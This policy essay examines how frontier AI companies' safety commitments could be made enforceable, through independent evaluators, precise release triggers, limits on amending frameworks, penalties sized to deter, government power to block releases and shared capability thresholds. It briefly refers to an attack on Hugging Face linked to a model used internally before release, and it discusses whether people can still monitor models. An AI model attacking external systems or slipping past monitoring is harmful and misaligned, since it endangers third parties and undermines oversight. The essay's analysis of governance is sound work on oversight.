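An auditor needs to read things that a company should not publish, such as the details of how it protects its weights. The usual remedy is to show the auditor all the evidence and give the public a reasoned conclusion and a notice of what is missing. Readers of METR's work, for example, know that Anthropic removed important evidence and roughly which subjects it concerned, but they still depend on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

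A second qualified group with access to the same evidence would reduce that dependence. If both groups independently reached the same conclusion, readers would have less reason to worry that one had misread ambiguous figures. Legislators could also demand the full version. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidential report to a regulator would achieve something similar without a political fight each time, as long as the regulator had staff who could understand it.

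Outside testers also tend to start late. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before the launch. A tester with a few weeks may miss abilities that users find within months, and a company with a launch date is unlikely to welcome a surprising result. The company's staff may also use the model long before any outsider sees it. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

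One remedy is to separate reviews from launches, as Anthropic does with its regular Risk Reports. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Embedded evaluators could go further and follow a model during training. Even without the power to block a release, they would learn about a problem while the company could still fix it easily.

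## Triggers and amendment rules that a company cannot easily escape

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in a model can only warn the company, unless a rule already requires a specific response. Companies have found ways around such rules. xAI decided that a coding model fell outside its limit on dishonest answers, OpenAI interpreted an unclear requirement in its own favour, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before a launch. Better triggers would have ruled out these choices before the companies had models to sell.

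### What a trigger has to settle in advance

A trigger should be specific enough that two people with the same data would agree on whether its condition applies. xAI's limit of 50% on the MASK benchmark meets that standard, but OpenAI's criterion of "meaningful" help to novices does not. The rule also has to specify which models it covers, or a company can exempt one, as xAI did.

The required action needs to be as precise as the trigger. Meta's promise to stop development is precise enough, but almost any change would satisfy a promise to strengthen safeguards.

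Tests often finish late or give unclear results, so a trigger also needs a default for when evidence is missing or unclear. Without one, OpenAI could choose to be cautious about the hacking skills of GPT-5.3-Codex but not about its possible autonomy. A written default would remove that choice and give companies a reason to test well, because missing or unclear results would delay the launch.

Finally, the person who applies the rule should not profit from a release. OpenAI (2025) stated before the French summit that its board's Safety and Security Committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The committee has more power than the Safety Advisory Group, but its members are directors of the organisation that wants to release the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, but there are only narrow circumstances in which Anthropic needs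 its approval to accept a risk.

### The same test result under two triggers

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could have written its trigger for biological weapons in either of two ways.

| | Weak trigger | Strong trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Heron gives novices "meaningful" help | Novices with Heron complete at least three times as many laboratory steps as novices with only the internet |
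| Unclear or missing evidence | No rule | The threshold counts as crossed unless the 95% confidence interval lies wholly below three |
| Action | The company "may" add safeguards | No release until filters block 95% of dangerous requests in a test the company has never seen |
| Who decides | The chief executive | An outside laboratory that a regulator chooses |
| Amendment | At any time | No weakening for a model already in training or testing |

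In the trial, novices with Heron completed twice as many steps as the others. Few people took part, so the confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data) is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1. The filters will take two months to build, and the launch is three weeks away.

The weak trigger allows the chief executive to decide that a doubling is not "meaningful" because no volunteer finished the whole task. Even a chief executive who thought the help was meaningful could comply with the rule by switching on some account monitoring, and still launch on time.

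Under the strong trigger, the laboratory sees that the interval extends above three. The trial has not ruled out a threefold improvement, so the threshold counts as crossed and the launch is delayed by five or six weeks. The company might avoid this by running a larger trial. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of volunteers, so quadrupling that number would narrow the interval to about 1.6 to 2.5 if the ratio stayed at two. Heron could then launch without the filters.

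Even the strong trigger has loopholes. A company could repeat the trial until it got a low ratio, so the rule should require it to pool all the results. It could also choose easy tasks. If the internet group already completes 40% of the steps, no model can help anyone triple that score, so none will ever cross the threshold. The outside laboratory therefore has to choose the tasks as well as read the results.

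### Rules for changing the rules

A company can escape even a precise trigger by rewriting it. According to Gallagher, one of the main gaps in current law is that nothing prevents a company from weakening a commitment.

The most common amendment rule requires a company to publish its reasons. California's SB 53 requires this within 30 days of a material change. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must log how and why they changed their frameworks, and must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its policy and archives the goals in its safety roadmap that it has completed or "meaningfully modified". Published reasons make it easier to criticise a company for weakening its framework, but the company can still weaken it.

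A notice period would make the company wait between announcing a change and applying it. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a change to publish it, so the public gets no warning. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect but set no minimum interval, so one day would have been enough. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. A company could follow the same steps with, say, 90 days' notice. But a company often knows months ahead that a model will cross a threshold, as OpenAI did with biology in early 2025, so it could announce a change early enough for the notice period to end before the model gets there.

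Requiring an outsider's consent to amendments would be stronger. SB 53 contains no such requirement, and Anthropic needed no regulator's permission to withdraw its pause commitment. American nuclear regulation offers a model. An operator can change its plant or procedures without approval if the change adds no more than a minimal risk, but it needs the regulator's approval for riskier changes and for any change to the technical specifications in its licence.

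The most direct protection would be to bar a company from weakening a rule for any model already in training or testing. No frontier framework or AI law appears to contain such a bar. Drug companies accept a similar restriction when they commit to a trial's main outcome measure before anyone learns which patients received the drug. Under such a bar, Anthropic would still have had to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 against skilled rogue employees. It would also have had to judge its mid-July 2026 models by the AI research threshold that applied before the 8 July amendment.

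Companies nearly always have some model in testing, so the restriction should apply to each model separately instead of freezing the whole framework. Some amendments, like Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel weapons, are stricter in one respect and looser in another. In such cases, a company could test the model under both versions and follow the stricter result, though this would sometimes require extra tests.

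A rule that a company can tighten but never loosen would discourage it from promising much in the first place. This is a good reason to let companies loosen a rule with outside consent instead of forbidding it. Companies should also be able to tighten a rule immediately, since a notice period would only delay the protection.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Economists since Gary Becker, who set out the idea in 1968, have often treated deterrence as a comparison of expected values. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of detection, p, times the penalty, F, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, G:

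p × F > G

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, about the rate Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, skips a required test to release a model one month early. Its revenue is about $1.67 billion a month. If the new model raises that by 10% for the month and half of the extra revenue is profit, the company gains about $83 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while the European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million.

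| Extra revenue from the early month | Gain | Gain compared with a $1 million penalty | Chance of detection needed for a 3% fine to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $17 million | 17 times as large | 3% |
| 10% | $83 million | 83 times as large | 14% |
| 30% | $250 million | 250 times as large | 42% |

California's penalty does not deter the company in any of these cases, even if detection is certain. In the middle case, a court would have to find 84 separate violations and impose the maximum penalty for each before the penalties exceeded the gain. A fine of 3% of turnover can deter, and it works equally well for larger companies because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue. But 3% is the maximum, and if the European Commission fined the company a tenth of that, or $60 million, the early release would still be profitable.

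Better detection helps only when the penalty is large enough. With a $600 million fine, audits that raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would raise the expected fine from $30 million to $120 million, which is enough to deter the company in the middle case. With a $1 million fine, the same audits would add only $150,000 to the expected fine.

The true gain could be much larger or smaller than these figures. Gallagher reports that OpenAI was worth $730 billion, so an early release that raised its value by 0.1% would bring its shareholders $730 million. But Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced new limits on its own speed, including a delay to its next model. This suggests that investors do not always punish delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

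The sum also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the departure of staff who object, which may deter a company more than a state penalty does. To make the penalty sufficient, a legislature could set it at the company's gain divided by the chance of detection. At a 20% chance, an $83 million gain would call for a penalty of about $415 million. Alternatively, a public authority could block the release, which would remove the gain.

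### Who could stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law in June 2026, eight days apart, and they disagreed about this power. OpenAI's blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

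Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security + Technology, found that this arrangement is closer to advice than to a mandatory gate. She particularly criticized the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. Khan suggested that a missed deadline lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

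Suppose CAISI examined Heron and recommended the filters. The company could publish a reply saying that account monitoring was enough, and launch on schedule. If it rejected this public warning and then caused a disaster, it would struggle to persuade a court that it had not known of the danger, but as Khan points out, liability after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. On this point it is clearly stronger than OpenAI's proposal, because Heron's company could not publish a disagreement and carry on. Khan compares Anthropic's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated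 AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts of its framework than others.

The companies also differ over state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's opposite view that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that compliance with it should not protect a company from liability. Khan warns that Congress could abolish working state rules years before the federal tests exist.

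In the same November essay, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Such a rule is hard to evade because it depends on a date rather than a finding that the model is dangerous. The law would still have to define "new model", or companies could avoid the wait by describing major upgrades as small updates.

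The federal government has so far left these decisions with the companies. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Earlier that month, Karpf had questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). That conflict of interest is a reason to move these decisions outside the companies, as Amodei's own June proposal would partly do.

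### Standards that companies do not write

A government that can block releases still needs a standard for deciding when to do so. If companies write that standard, they keep much of their influence over the result. OpenAI's blueprint asks CAISI to develop its methods for measuring AI self-improvement with developers and others, and relies partly on the developers' own measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over the text.

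Gallagher recommends the arrangement used in American financial reporting, where a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules under the oversight of a federal regulator. She also describes Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient body, so the government would have to check the results and withdraw licences.

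Accounting has a large advantage over AI safety because accountants have measured money for centuries. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that SB 53 is right to avoid detailed requirements while the technology changes so fast. This is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against an expert body that can revise its standards every few months. It is weaker still against rules that need no new science, such as a ban on changing a threshold during testing.

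OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* added that a network of national institutions could agree on methods and recognise one another's evidence. Shared methods would make it harder for a company to choose the most convenient test, but each country would still have to decide what happens after a bad result.

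### Thresholds shared between companies

Competing companies could also agree to stop at the same point, which would answer the complaint that a careful company falls behind. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for the pace of development. It stressed that such an agreement should not replace government action.

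In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

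OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of two is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's private test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

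*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to a limit on computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so such a limit would gradually loosen.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised two problems on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that this measure does not capture. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

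An independent body could solve the first problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second problem is more serious, because a company could stay within the limit while its finished models became much more capable. A shared threshold would therefore also need tests of the finished models, and the results of those tests are uncertain.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal names a possible measurement but leaves out most of what would make a trigger hard to evade. A voluntary agreement would also be fragile, since the company that left first could gain the most. Legislation could hold all the companies in one country to the same threshold and would reduce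 the danger that competition authorities treat their agreement as a cartel.

### Poor tests, careless rivals and captured regulators

Strict triggers can rest on tests that measure the wrong thing, which may hold back a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. High stakes also put pressure on the evaluators, as Holden Karnofsky argued when he defended Anthropic's rewrite. One answer is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Opus 4 used extra computing but caused no announced delay, so a false alarm would have done little harm. An unclear result can reasonably trigger safeguards of that kind, but a long halt needs firmer evidence or an outsider who can end it.

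In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) draws a different conclusion from the poor state of the science. He fears that if companies must argue that each model is safe, auditors under pressure will accept weak arguments and certify dangerous models as safe. He would prefer fixed limits as a stopgap, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old in AI research. A fixed delay does not depend on a test, but it holds back harmless models too. It seems best suited to AI research, where good tests are scarce and a mistake could affect every later model.

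Delay can also help less careful rivals. Westover concedes that a pause could last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the United States is several months ahead of China, and thinks the practical lead is larger because Chinese developers build on American progress. A delay of a few weeks would use up only part of such a lead. OpenAI described its September pause as costly, but the pause lasted less than two weeks and OpenAI remained one of the leading developers. This evidence supports short, targeted delays better than indefinite ones. A national law would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

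Finally, regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee. The accounting board, which Gallagher recommends as a model, proposed in 1993 that companies count employee stock options as an expense. It backed down after strong opposition from business and Congress, and adopted the rule only in 2004, after the Enron scandal. In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

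Khan recommends published methods, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the industry, and a formal process for changing rules. She also thinks government staff could test the models themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers. These measures would not guarantee independence, because the government would still have to hire many of its experts from the companies. But the FAA could at least ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, and it kept the plane out of service for 20 months, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI could only recommend such a step.
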